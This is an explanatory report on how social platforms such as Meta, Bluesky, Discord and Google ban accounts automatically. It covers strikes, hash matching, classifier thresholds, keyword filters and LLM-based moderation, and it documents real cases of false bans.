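# Automated account bans on social platforms: how false bans arise and what legal liability has to do with them

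## What an account ban is and who decides on it

An account ban is the permanent closure of a user's account by a social platform such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. It is the heaviest penalty in content moderation, the enforcement of a platform's rules on what users may post and how they may behave. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls it "disabling" an account. A ban is false if the user did not break the rule the platform based it on.

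Much of what outsiders know about Meta's bans comes from the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions independently. For years the Board ruled only on individual pieces of content. In June 2026 it published its first decision on a permanent ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), which also explains how Meta decides to close an account.

### Posts, suspensions and bans

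Most moderation does not affect the user's account. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, requires platforms to file a statement of reasons for their moderation decisions in a public database. The European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical guide to that database, lists many actions a platform can take on a single post, including removing it, blocking access to it, showing it to fewer people, hiding it from minors and labelling it. The guide lists only two actions for the account itself, suspension and termination. According to the Commission, platforms filed about 3.8 billion statements over six months. The most common restrictions were blocking access to content and removing it, and account penalties were not among the top three.

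A suspension is ordinarily temporary and ends by itself, but Meta also uses the word for a ban that is not yet final. A Facebook user who tries to log in may see the notice "We suspended your account", and then usually has 180 days to appeal, according to Knutsson's *Meta launches community notes for Facebook to replace fact-checking*. Baig's *I've Been Banned From Facebook and Instagram Without Cause. Can I Appeal?* says that if those days run out, Meta offers no further review and the account is gone. The Australian consumer group CHOICE described the case of Micki Websdane, a Facebook user who read that Meta had suspended her for 180 days and could only guess why. She appealed and recovered part of her account.

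When Meta bans a user, the user loses the whole account, not just a single post. The owner cannot log in and loses their contacts and followers, and other people can no longer see the profile. The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments in the June case, most of them from users who did not understand their own bans or thought them wrong. Many had lost business contacts as well as friends, and some described damage to their income or mental health. Many also said they could not download their own photos and posts. The Board calls such reports anecdotal, and people with a grievance are the most likely to write in, so the comments are weak evidence of how often bans go wrong but better evidence of the harm bans cause.

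Under Meta's *Account Integrity* policy, the company may also close a banned user's other accounts and any new ones opened to get around the ban. Some commenters had opened a new account just so they could pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes access to support staff, but got no useful help there. Others lost the new account too, for breaking the rule against returning after a ban. Yet one of Baig's readers, shut out of both Facebook and Instagram, reported being advised to sign up again with another email address.

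### Meta's two routes to a ban

The Oversight Board describes two processes for banning accounts that run mostly in parallel. Meta can ban an account for a single violation it considers "egregious", or for smaller violations once their number reaches a limit.

The Board calls the single-violation track "one and done". Meta's standard example is posting child sexual exploitation content. The company told the Board that credible threats of violence, dealing in high-risk drugs and human exploitation can also lead to a ban after one violation. Its staff judge these cases individually, considering factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", and Meta has not published a complete list of the violations that qualify.

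In the June case, an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. She complained to people she knew at Meta, and the company's specialists eventually reviewed the account and closed it. The account was near the limit for accumulated violations but had not crossed it, so Meta banned it because of the threats. The Board agreed with the ban. The case is useful for showing how Meta decides on a ban, but it is not an example of a false one.

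The counting track works with strikes. A strike is a mark against an account for one violation, and Meta does not give one for every post it removes. Meta's *Counting strikes* sets out the exceptions:

- Most violations earn no strike if the post is more than 90 days old. For more severe ones the cut-off is four years.
- Several posts that Meta removes together, without a notice for each, may count as one strike.
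- Some violations never count, such as sharing one's own financial details, which Meta removes to prevent fraud.

All strikes expire after one year. Someone who collects nine of them at even intervals over three years therefore never has more than about three at a time, while nine in a few months bring that person well up the scale. Meta's *Restricting accounts*, a page last updated in November 2024, gives the scale for most violations on Facebook:

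| Strikes on a Facebook account | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | Warning |
| 2 to 6 | Temporary loss of particular features, such as posting in groups |
| 7 | No posting or commenting for 1 day |
| 8 | The same for 3 days |
| 9 | The same for 7 days |
| 10 or more | The same for 30 days |

When the Oversight Board refers to suspensions on Facebook, it means the 1-day to 30-day blocks. If violations continue after that, Meta closes the account. Meta has separate limits for ordinary and "severe" strikes, but its public pages on strikes give no fixed number for either. The pages are also inconsistent about the lesser penalties. On Meta's *Disabling accounts* page, a 30-day block or a ban becomes possible after five strikes, rather than the ten in the scale above. Users therefore cannot tell from these pages how close they are to a ban.

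Instagram has no such scale. Meta counts strikes there too, but it told the Oversight Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. It only blocks them temporarily from live broadcasting, a feature open to users with more than 1,000 followers. The account in the June case had received ten of these restrictions, seven of them for 30 days, and could still post during all of them. The restriction has no effect on someone with a few hundred followers, so a ban may be the first penalty they experience beyond warnings and removed posts.

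On the strike track, Meta has to make several mistakes to ban an innocent user, who should receive a notice of each strike and can contest it. One wrong strike can still ban someone who has already earned most of the strikes needed. On the single-violation track, one mistake is enough to ban an innocent user, and no warning comes first. Many of the people who wrote to the Board said that Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation content when they had never posted any. Nobody can confirm these claims from the comments alone, but if they are true, the bans came from the single-violation track.

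Neither track requires the user to have written anything. Meta's page about disabling accounts lists other signals that may lead to a ban, including liking or saving forbidden material and belonging to a group that the company has removed for severe violations. A profile alone can also lead to a ban. In February 2026 Meta closed an Instagram account whose picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement, and whose name contained a racial slur. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), the account had posted nothing except the picture.

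### Who decides: staff, contractors and software

Platform staff, contractors and software share the work of banning accounts, with software doing most of it. Staff write the rules, build the detection systems and handle the difficult cases. Contractors, usually employees of outside firms, do much of the routine reviewing. Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta has long sent part of this reviewing to Kenya to save money.

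Meta's *Detecting violations* gives a figure of more than 15,000 reviewers, which may well predate the staff cuts of 2026. Reviewers cannot look at everything, because Facebook and Instagram users post billions of items a day. Meta's *How technology detects violations* (October 2023) said that the company removed millions of posts and accounts daily, most of them automatically. Automated removal began with spam. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) announced that software would take the first look at more content of all types, and in 2026 the company has been handing still more of the work to AI.

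"Automatically" can mean several things, though, and for a banned user the differences matter a great deal.

In the mildest form of automation, software flags a post or an account and a person decides what to do about it. Meta's systems also sort the queue for reviewers, so software influences which cases a person sees first even when people make all the decisions.

Elsewhere the software imposes the penalty itself, and a person reviews the case later or not at all. Meta removed accounts of the No Kings movement this way in October 2026, around the weekend of a nationwide protest the movement had planned against policies of President Donald Trump. The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) quotes a Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, who apologised and said that the "automated action was clearly taken in error". Meta's engineers had looked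 for the cause, but a user without a national movement behind them should probably not expect that much attention.

Software can also decide the appeal. Baig's reader sent Meta a video of her face to prove her identity, and her appeal was refused within minutes. Many people who submitted comments to the Oversight Board were also refused almost immediately and concluded that no human had been involved. A fast refusal doesn't prove this, since a hurried reviewer can also decide a case in seconds. But the Board still warned against running an appeal through the same automated process that produced the ban.

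Sometimes a person decides on a ban without software having flagged the account. Two users reported the Iron Guard account to Meta, for example, and Meta banned it after a human reviewer judged that the picture broke the rules. Human reviewers can also be wrong, so software does not cause every false ban.

The DSA database covers part of this. For each decision, a platform must enter whether it detected the material automatically, and separately whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. Over the same six months, the European Commission counted 43% of decisions as fully automated. That figure covers 367 platforms and every kind of restriction, most of them on content, so it doesn't measure the share of bans that software imposes. The Commission's form also has no field for appeals, so the data don't show whether a person later reconsidered a ban or software confirmed it.

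In this report, an "automated" ban is one that software imposed before any person examined the case, even if a person later handled the appeal. A ban is not automated if software only flagged the account and a reviewer closed it. "Human review" means that a person sees the evidence and can reverse the outcome, so a reply from a support agent who can only repeat the original notice does not count.

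### Where the law comes in

Liability is legal responsibility that can lead to damages, fines or criminal penalties for a company. A user who posts a libel or an illegal image may be liable for it. The platform may also be liable for carrying the post or for leaving it up after a complaint, depending on the country and the kind of material.

Immunity is a legal rule that protects a platform from liability. It can cover what users post, so that the victim of a libel cannot collect damages from the platform. It can also cover the platform's own moderation, so a user banned by mistake may have no claim either.

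*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal et al., 2024) describes the Digital Services Act (DSA) as a reform of platform liability. Meta's terms, as copied in ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), allow the company to close an account "where we are required to do so for legal reasons" or if the user repeatedly infringes other people's intellectual property.

Strikes and "egregious" violations are categories set by Meta, not by statute. Platforms filing in the DSA database must state whether they acted against illegal content or against a breach of their own terms, and the violation they report most often is a miscellaneous breach of terms. This might mean that the law has little to do with most penalties, or equally that companies write strict terms, and set their software to enforce them strictly, so that they never have to argue about legality in court. The reported ground for a penalty is not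 enough to establish which explanation is right. That depends on why companies chose their rules and settings, and specifically on whether they ban people wrongly because the law makes it risky not to.

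## How software comes to ban an account

Software closes most of the Instagram accounts that Meta shuts down in the European Union. In its *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), which the DSA requires, Meta counted 43.7 million account terminations there from January to June 2025 and classed 40.4 million of them, or 92%, as automated. Most of the 43.7 million were under the Account Integrity policy, which covers persistent rule-breaking and ban evasion. Meta closed about 6.5 million accounts on other grounds, and software closed roughly half of those. One spammer may own thousands of accounts, so the totals are a poor guide to how many people lost one.

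Every automated ban starts with a signal, a measurable fact about a post, an account or a login. The software then applies rules that staff wrote in advance to determine the penalty.

### The signals

The simplest signal is a match with something the platform has already judged. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with the hashes of known illegal files. An exact hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so a match almost certainly means the files are identical, but anyone can avoid a match with a trivial edit. A perceptual hash summarises how a picture looks, for example its pattern of light and dark areas, so a resized copy gets nearly the same hash. The software counts the positions at which two perceptual hashes differ and treats the pictures as the same if the count is within a limit that someone has to choose.

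It is hard to choose how closely an image must match a known violation before software removes it. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives an example with three images. One contains false information about public health, another is a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar at the top, and a third looks almost identical, but two changed words make the headline true. Loose matching removes the true version along with the false one, while strict matching misses the screenshot.

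Matching also depends on the list being accurate. Meta compares web addresses, text, images, audio and video with items it has already found to break its rules. If one of those findings was wrong, the software repeats the mistake on every account that posts a copy. Meta rechecks an entry when its figures, such as the share of successful appeals, look abnormal.

A platform can have people review a match before it bans an account. The social network Bluesky, which had about 41 million users at the end of 2025, uses hash matching to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to its transparency report for that year (Bluesky, 2026), its software takes a matching file out of public view before any user or moderator sees it. Specialists then examine the file and prepare a report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases. People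 reviewed 98.9% of Bluesky's child safety takedowns.

Hash matching cannot find new material, so platforms look for it with classifiers, which are models that score how likely a post or account is to break a rule. Bluesky sends every uploaded image and video to Hive, a company that sells image classifiers. Hive returns scores between 0 and 1 for 128 classes, arranged in 54 groups. The group for blood, for example, has four classes (very bloody, slightly bloody, other blood and no blood), and their scores add up to 1. Text classifiers do the same with words, and Meta has models that predict whether a post is hate speech. To learn what proportion of posts scoring 0.96 break the rule, a platform has to have people check a sample, because the score does not mean that 96% of them do.

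Keyword lists are cruder because they detect a word without regard to how it is used. Bluesky uses one to check the lists of accounts that users compile and share. When someone reports such a list, software searches its title and description for toxic terms and, if it finds any, hides the list from everyone except its owner, who can reword it and appeal. Meta keeps a list of slurs, and in the June case it confirmed to the Oversight Board that this list included an anti-gay term from one of the removed posts. Some of Meta's reviewers also have a tool that highlights slurs, so a word list can help a person decide as well as trigger software.

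Other signals come from an account's behaviour, regardless of what the user posts. Meta limits how fast an account can post or perform other actions, in order to catch bots. Under its account integrity policy, Meta may also ask for more information, rather than impose an immediate ban, when an account appears hijacked, automated, or empty and long unused. The policy doesn't list the signs of these problems. A typical sign of hijacking is a login from a new country followed by a changed password, but a traveller might do the same. If a thief does get in and posts forbidden material, the violations count against the owner. Some of the people who wrote to the Oversight Board said they had lost accounts after strangers took them over.

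User reports are the remaining source. Bluesky received almost 10 million in 2025. It says that a moderator reviews what users report, and that repeated reports of the same post do not speed up the review. At Meta, a report may never reach a person, because Meta lets its technology automatically act or take no action on reported content that it can analyse. According to the Oversight Board, when users report a whole account, Meta assesses the profile picture, the name, the strike history and a limited number of recent posts.

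### From a score to a penalty

A classifier only produces a score. At Meta, a separate enforcement system determines whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to reviewers. Bluesky describes a similar division, in which "high-confidence" signals may lead to immediate action and weaker ones go to moderators. With two thresholds, for example, a platform might act at once on scores of 0.95 and above and send scores from 0.70 up to 0.95 to reviewers. The reviewers would see the doubtful cases, but they would not see the model's high-scoring mistakes before the platform acted on them. *Statement of reason details*, an entry in the European Commission's DSA database, concerns a text post from May 2026 that a platform both detected and judged by automated means.

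Bluesky is unusual in having published its thresholds. It made its rule engine, Automod, open source in April 2024. A Hive score of 0.96 or more for self-harm triggers a self-harm label, and a score of 0.90 or more for sexual activity triggers the label "porn". That second rule treats a post that scores 0.89 the same as one that scores 0.10. Automod uses only 16 of Hive's 128 classes. These rules attach warning labels to posts and do not ban anyone, and Bluesky may have changed them since.

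People set the threshold and can change it without changing the model. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced such a change in January 2025, when he promised to tune the company's filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Raising a threshold keeps the software from removing some posts that follow the rules, but it also leaves up more posts that break them.

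Before a new tool goes live, Meta runs it in a mode that only logs what it would have done, and human reviewers check the results. Once the tool is live, the company tracks how many actions it takes, how many users appeal and how many of them win. This monitoring should catch a tool that suddenly breaks, though not always before it does damage. A bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). A tool that is consistently wrong about a small group of users is harder to spot this way, because its figures never look abnormal.

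The penalty is another separate choice, as the same score could lead to a warning or a ban. Bluesky issued 13,192 temporary suspensions in 2025, nearly all with human involvement and most for 24 hours, whereas its automated takedowns are "nearly always permanent". Bluesky says it automates enforcement only for clear-cut violations, chiefly by spam networks, bots and people evading bans. That is sensible if the signal is close to certain, but if it isn't, the user gets the heaviest penalty with the least review.

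### An audit of Bluesky's labels

Outsiders can check some of this on Bluesky because the network publishes its moderation labels as a public stream. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) analysed about 10.7 million labels that Bluesky put on posts in 2025. They could not see whether software or a person had applied each label, so they measured the delay between the post and the label. They assumed that labels applied in seconds come from software and labels applied after hours or days involve people.

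| Label on a post | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Spam | 1.7 seconds |
| Porn | 5.5 seconds |
| Self-harm | 10.2 seconds |
| Takedown | 8.5 hours |
| Rude | 8.4 days |
| Threat | 10.8 days |

Bluesky's own figures are largely consistent with this. The company reports that software applied 95% of all labels and that moderators applied every "rude", "intolerant" and "threat" label by hand. It is less clear how much people are involved in takedowns. Half of the takedown labels came between 7.3 and 9.7 hours after the post, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign of human oversight. But they also found that the roughly 210,000 posts with this label contained only about 31,000 distinct ones. Mass clean-ups of copied posts would produce the same narrow band of delays without anyone reading each post.

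To test accuracy, two of the researchers judged 1,000 labelled posts, and a third settled disagreements. They considered 83.7% harmful. The proportion was 90.3% for the mostly automated labels and 75.5% for the manual ones. This does not show that software judges better than people, because the software had the easier categories, such as explicit sex, and the researchers saw replies without the surrounding conversation, which Bluesky's moderators may have had. In another 1,000 posts drawn at random, the researchers found 27 harmful ones, and Bluesky had labelled six of those.

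The researchers also looked for unlabelled pictures that resembled labelled ones, and judged 36 of them harmful. In 22 cases, at least one relevant score was below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught some of these, but also more innocent pictures. The other 14 had high scores in classes for which Automod has no rule. The self-harm label was also wrongly applied to some posts that used an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back to make a political point.

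The audit is less informative about bans. The researchers counted about two million takedown labels on accounts, by far the most common account label, but they measured delays only for posts. It remains unknown how many of those accounts software closed by itself.

### How removals add up to a ban

Most bans for repeated violations begin with posts, and software removes most of those. On Instagram in the EU, Meta took down 14.3 million posts and other items, not counting advertising, in the first half of 2025, and 86% of the removals were automated. The share varies a great deal by rule:

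| Instagram rule | Items removed in the EU | Share automated |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 6.83 million | 99.6% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 1.70 million | 92% |
| Hateful conduct | 1.44 million | 89% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.80 million | 61% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 0.17 million | 52% |
| Restricted goods and services | 0.27 million | 35% |

TikTok automates even more. Drecksler (2026) reports in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* that the company removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. Bluesky leaves hostile speech to human moderators, but it has far less content to check.

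When removing a post earns the account a strike, the software only has to add one to a count. According to the Oversight Board, Meta disables accounts "at scale" once they reach a strike limit. The people who set that limit did so without considering the particular user. If software removed all the posts, no person has reviewed the posts or the account by the time it is disabled. Even if reviewers removed some of the posts, each reviewer ruled on only one and may not have known that the account was close to its limit.

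Bluesky introduced a strike system in November 2025 with four levels of severity. Penalties escalate automatically from warnings to longer suspensions and finally a ban. Bluesky describes the top level inconsistently, with one passage providing for a permanent ban after a first "critical" violation and another allowing up to four.

Users can keep strikes from adding up by appealing removals. If Meta finds that a post followed the rules, it restores the post and cancels the strike. This protects people who contest every removal, even those that seem trivial.

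### How a ban spreads to other accounts

A link to a banned account is also a signal for banning other accounts. Meta's policy covers a banned user's other accounts, any replacements, and accounts with "close linkage" to a network that breaks the rules. A linked account can be banned even if it has posted nothing forbidden. In the June case, Meta closed several other accounts linked to the same man, and the Oversight Board mentions posts about the journalist on only two of them.

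Bluesky also removes people who return after a ban, and did so 14,659 times in 2025. Its child safety staff look for links between users suspended over such material, to stop networks from forming. This makes sense against real networks, because a spammer or abuser who loses one account will use another.

When software bans an account because it is linked to a banned one, it repeats any mistake made in the first ban. If the first ban was false, the link is not evidence that the owner did anything wrong. The link itself can also be wrong, for instance when two people share a phone or run a business page together. A Chicago photographer lost his Instagram account and his personal Facebook page together, and Meta later restored both, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'*.

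If a user posts forbidden content to a Facebook Page or group that they manage, Meta may also count the strike against the Page or group. A group can also get strikes for other people's posts that its manager approved.

### An invented account, from first signal to last

In this hypothetical example, Mara is a make-up artist who creates fake wounds for films and posts about 200 photos of them a year. Her platform removes pictures that score 0.95 or more for self-harm, sends those that score from 0.70 to 0.95 to a reviewer, and bans any account that gets ten strikes within a year.

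In March she posts a photo of a latex cut on an actor's forearm. It scores 0.97, so the software removes it within seconds and gives her a strike. She has lost one photo and received a warning, so she doesn't appeal. A week later a similar photo in poorer light scores 0.81 and goes to a reviewer, who reads the caption about the film and leaves the photo up. That decision doesn't restore the March photo, which no one has reviewed, or remove her strike.

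By November the software has removed eight more photos with scores above 0.95, and Mara has nine strikes. She then posts a cropped version of the March photo for a portfolio. The platform had added the original to its list of known violations, and the crop is close enough to match, so she gets her tenth strike and the platform closes her account. An hour later it also closes her business page, which has the same owner. When she opens a new account on the same phone, the software treats it as ban evasion.

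A limit of ten strikes protects most people from a false ban. If software wrongly removes one in 2,000 of an ordinary user's photos, and each mistake is independent of the others, someone who posts 200 a year will practically never reach ten strikes. But Mara's ordinary work looks like a violation. If she also posts 200 photos a year and the software wrongly removes one in 20, she can expect ten strikes a year, and her chance of a ban within the year is slightly better than even. The strike system filters out random errors much better than errors the model repeats on the same kind of picture.

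### What large language models change

An older classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and gives a score for the category it was trained on. A platform can instead use a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It can give the LLM the written policy, the post's caption, the surrounding conversation and, if the model accepts images, the photo, and ask whether the post breaks the rule. Singh and colleagues suggest this as a remedy for Automod's rigidity, since such a model could apply the purpose of a policy instead of a fixed set of scores. An LLM would quite possibly have recognised Mara's photos as film make-up.

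Meta is moving in this direction with what it calls "more advanced AI systems". According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), they cover the languages of 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages under the older systems, and handle slang, code words and changing emoji meanings better. To find impersonators of public figures, they use profile details and posting patterns instead of only matching names. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, they caught more than twice as many violations as human reviewers and cut the rate of mistakes by over 60%. Meta reported these results itself, and they cover only a few kinds of violation, which don't include breaches of the child exploitation rules behind many of the complaints to the Oversight Board.

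Staff still have to decide how certain the model must be before the platform acts. If the model gives a score, they set a threshold, as before. If it answers yes or no, the wording of the question serves as the threshold, because "Does this break the rule?" will catch more posts than "Does this clearly break the rule?". Interpreting a post more accurately also doesn't make a strict rule less strict. If Mara's platform forbids every realistic image of a cut forearm, fictional or not, an LLM may remove her photos more consistently than the old classifier did.

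Staff also decide the penalty. Using an LLM to judge single posts does not change the strike limit, the permanent ban or the rule on linked accounts. Meta's staff also set the accuracy a model must reach before it replaces an existing system. The company requires the model to do better than current methods, but a model can meet that standard and still be wrong about a particular user. Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but this review happens after the user has lost the account.

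## False bans from keywords, images and unusual activity

Platforms seldom tell banned users which post or login led to the ban. Companies have admitted to many false bans but explained few of them, and users have guessed at the causes of the rest. Most known cases seem to have one of four causes: a filter matched a harmless word, an image system matched a harmless picture, ordinary activity looked like that of a bot or an account thief, or someone broke the rules from a stolen account. Campaigners and platforms have not agreed on what caused the suspensions of LGBTQ accounts in 2026.

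### Keywords

In February 2019 YouTube closed the channels of several people who had posted videos of the mobile game Pokémon Go. Three of them had more than 3.5 million subscribers combined, according to the BBC's *YouTube backtracks after Pokemon 'child abuse' ban*. YouTube told the creators that their videos sexualised minors. Players use "CP" for combat points, a measure of a creature's strength, but elsewhere the letters can stand for "child pornography". Billiam Thies lost his channel over a video about another online game, Club Penguin, which he had shortened to "CP" in the title.

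Google, which owns YouTube, also closed Thies's entire Google account, including his email, so he couldn't look up what had happened. The Next Web reported that Nicholas Oyzon, who runs the channel Trainer Tips, lost his Google account too. He called on YouTube to have a person review a channel before closing it.

Google admitted the mistake and appears to have restored all the accounts, though Thies still had to appeal the finding against his video. The company would not tell the BBC whether "CP" had caused the bans or whether a person had reviewed the videos. The creators' theory is still convincing, because the videos were about two unrelated games and had little else in common that could suggest child abuse.

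On 14 March 2021, Twitter mistakenly locked the accounts of people who had tweeted the word "Memphis" and told them that they had posted someone's personal information, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*. Engadget (2021) reported that for 12 hours they could send direct messages but could not tweet, retweet or like. Some users made a game of tricking others into tweeting the word. Twitter also locked a Gizmodo reporter's account for 12 hours, although it had told the site that the problem was already solved.

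Twitter blamed a "bug", restored the accounts and declined to say more. SwiftOnSecurity, a pseudonymous security specialist, guessed that an employee had tried to block one street address but accidentally entered only the city. That guess would explain why the notices mentioned personal information, but Twitter never confirmed it.

Reddit's automated flagging of the word "Luigi" in March 2025 mostly affected posts. Prosecutors accuse Luigi Mangione of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024. In r/popculture, a community with more than 125,000 members, Reddit's AutoModerator tool flagged a post about the video game Luigi's Mansion 3 for moderators to "check for violence", according to The Verge's *A Reddit moderation tool is flagging ‘Luigi’ as potentially violent content*. *Reddit Is Restricting Luigi Mangione Discourse* (Pahwa, 2025) describes a screenshot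 of a similar flag on a comment that linked to a 1950s song called "Luigi".

Reddit denied having a sitewide filter for the name "Luigi". Its spokesperson said a temporary filter for words that might indicate a violation had been activated because r/popculture had only one moderator left. The moderator could still approve anything the filter caught. That moderator told The Verge that Reddit, not the community's own team, had added "Luigi" to the filter.

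Reddit did suspend one account in the affair, that of another r/popculture moderator. The community's moderators said the suspension was for approving comments that merely mentioned Luigi. Reddit said the suspended moderator had approved direct calls for violence, including one to assassinate the president, but a moderator denied this. This can't be called a keyword ban without seeing the comments.

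Keyword filters make such errors because they only compare strings of characters, while the meaning of a string depends on who uses it and where. A rule against "CP" might be right fairly often across a whole platform, but it will be wrong almost every time among Pokémon Go players, who use the term constantly.

A filter that searches for banned words anywhere in a text also finds them inside other words. Early internet filters were notorious for blocking the name of the English town of Scunthorpe, which contains an obscenity. Staff can set the filter to match only whole words, but it will then miss banned words that users disguise with an extra letter or spaces.

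Quotation is harder, because a woman who posts a threat she received, to show others, uses the same words as the man who sent it. Friends joking about killing each other over a lost football match may also use the words of a real threat. A word may be offensive in one language and ordinary in another, such as "negro", which is Spanish for "black". Staff can write exceptions only for the cases they think of, and hardly anyone writing a rule about a murder suspect would think of a big-band song.

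Reddit has since begun testing a tool that should handle context better. Rules Hub uses large language models to judge whether a post violates the "intent" of a community's rule (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). Reddit had tested it in over 700 communities by August 2026. Each community's moderators choose whether the tool flags suspected violations for them or removes the posts automatically, so it may still remove a post by mistake before anyone has checked it.

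Fraudsters copy the wording of real job listings, so even a system that reads the text perfectly may not be able to tell whether a job exists. In late April 2026, an AI system at Meta suspended the Facebook page of a small Brazilian newspaper, Gazeta de Vargem Grande, after flagging three of its job listings as fraudulent. The paper had built up the page since 2011 and had 45,000 followers there. According to LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine*, the management had verified the openings with the companies before publishing them.

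### Images

Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, has explained its false matches more fully than most platforms. In May 2026, users began losing their accounts after posting images that contained grids, such as chessboards, game textures and screenshots of video game inventories. About 8,200 people had been affected by early July, according to PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026). Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, describes one user who reported being permanently suspended for child sexual abuse material over a Minecraft screenshot.

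Discord said its software looks for similarity to known harmful material, but did not name the method. Outsiders suspect perceptual hashing, which compares pictures by their pattern of light and dark. This method could well rate two unrelated pictures as nearly the same if both have a strong grid pattern.

Discord says that an employee reviews every match, and that until then the software should only stop the user from uploading anything new. But a bug kept users banned, some possibly for weeks, after reviewers had recognised their pictures as harmless. Discord restored all the accounts and said that it should have noticed the problem sooner.

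The evidence that false bans happen at Meta is much stronger than the evidence about what causes them. Since 2025, many users have complained that Meta wrongly banned them for child sexual exploitation. The cases in this table come from ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* (2025), CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts* and WMAR-2 News.

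| User | Accounts Meta closed | Meta's explanation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Fossett-Lee, owner of a children's gym | The gym's, his own and one for his dog | "Removed in error" | Restored after a reporter asked |
| Diego Urbina, aged 19 | His social media accounts | "Removed in error" | Restored after a reporter asked |
| Sarah Jane Solomon | An Instagram account about her dogs | "We got this wrong" | Restored after a reporter asked |
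| Cambree Buschmann, a high school senior | Linked Instagram and Facebook accounts | None | Still closed when CBS News reported |
| Amy Kline, a tutor, and Mackenzie Blake, a student who works at a preschool | Their Instagram accounts | None | Restored after a reporter asked |

Meta did not say what led to the ban in any of these cases. Blake said that the company refused to tell her "due to privacy and security reasons". Users have had to guess, and some of their guesses don't involve image matching. In Boston 25 News' *‘More than devastating’*, Linda O'Connor, a great-grandmother, suspects a family photo of herself with her first great-grandchild. Rachel Froio, a restaurant owner, suspects a video of her employees that she had captioned "love these kids", which would mean the phrase triggered the ban. Accounts accused of involvement with abuse images or child exploitation may have been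 flagged because of a caption, a contact or a login.

Reporters bring Meta the most sympathetic cases, so the high share of restored accounts in the table is weak evidence about banned users in general. ABC7 News asked about three users, and Meta did not restore the third user's account, saying that it had broken the rules but not how. More than 500 users wrote to the BBC about lost accounts, according to a summary on Slashdot. The BBC's questions often led Meta to reverse a ban, though not always for long. A dress shop owner got her Instagram accounts back but lost her personal one again five minutes later.

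Meta admitted in June 2025 that it had wrongly banned some Facebook Groups, but denied a wider problem on Facebook or Instagram. It told ABC7 News that it had seen no evidence of a significant increase in mistakes. That could be true even if Meta had been making just as many mistakes for years.

An image can also be innocent even when the software correctly detects what it shows. In August 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times on a San Francisco father, identified only as Mark, whose toddler had a swollen groin. A nurse had asked for photos before a video consultation, and Mark's phone copied them to his Google account. Google closed the account and reported him. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. It said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos, and it objected to an older video in the account. The reviewers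 reached the wrong conclusion about the photos, probably because they lacked the medical history that the police later obtained.

### Unusual activity

On 28 November 2026 Noah Dunnagan, a software developer, posted a screenshot showing that Google had closed one of his accounts. Google notified him that the account "might have been created by a computer program or a bot", according to TechRadar's *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*. It was a secondary account that he had not used for some time. He had reactivated it for a free trial, according to Infobae's *Google ampliará la verificación por mensajes SMS para reducir las suspensiones* (2026). He lost access while trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Google let him download his data and appeal.

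Millions of people saw the post, and many developers concluded that they could lose their email and photos by using Google's AI products. A Google DeepMind employee promised to fix the problem, and Dunnagan had the account back within a day (Sharma, 2026, *A Google account ban just went viral*).

On 30 November Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" that had nothing to do with AI usage. It said that its software looks for signs of hijacking or abuse, much as a bank watches for fraudulent access, and that this was a rare false positive. In the full statement, published by NDTV Profit, Google did not say how rare such errors are or which signs led it to suspend Dunnagan. One sign may have been that an old account suddenly became active again to claim a free trial, since people who run bots also want free trials.

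According to the statement, a user who breaks the rules of Gemini or Antigravity would also normally get a warning first and then lose access to only that service. Google calls this its "standard approach" but does not promise to follow it, and its generative AI policy still allows it to restrict a user's whole account in certain circumstances, as NDTV Profit points out.

To reduce such lockouts, Google said it would use SMS verification much more widely, letting users regain access by entering a code sent to their phone. The rollout was due to begin on 1 December 2026. This should help people in Dunnagan's position, because a code can show within seconds that the person logging in has the right phone. It won't help someone like Mark, whose identity Google never doubted, or users who no longer have the phone number on file.

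Another developer, Ed Andersen, complained the same weekend that Google had frozen his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. He said the freeze then stopped his advertising income and YouTube earnings. He didn't claim to have lost his entire Google account, though some people who shared his post assumed he had. A Google employee contacted him, but the company didn't mention his case in its statement.

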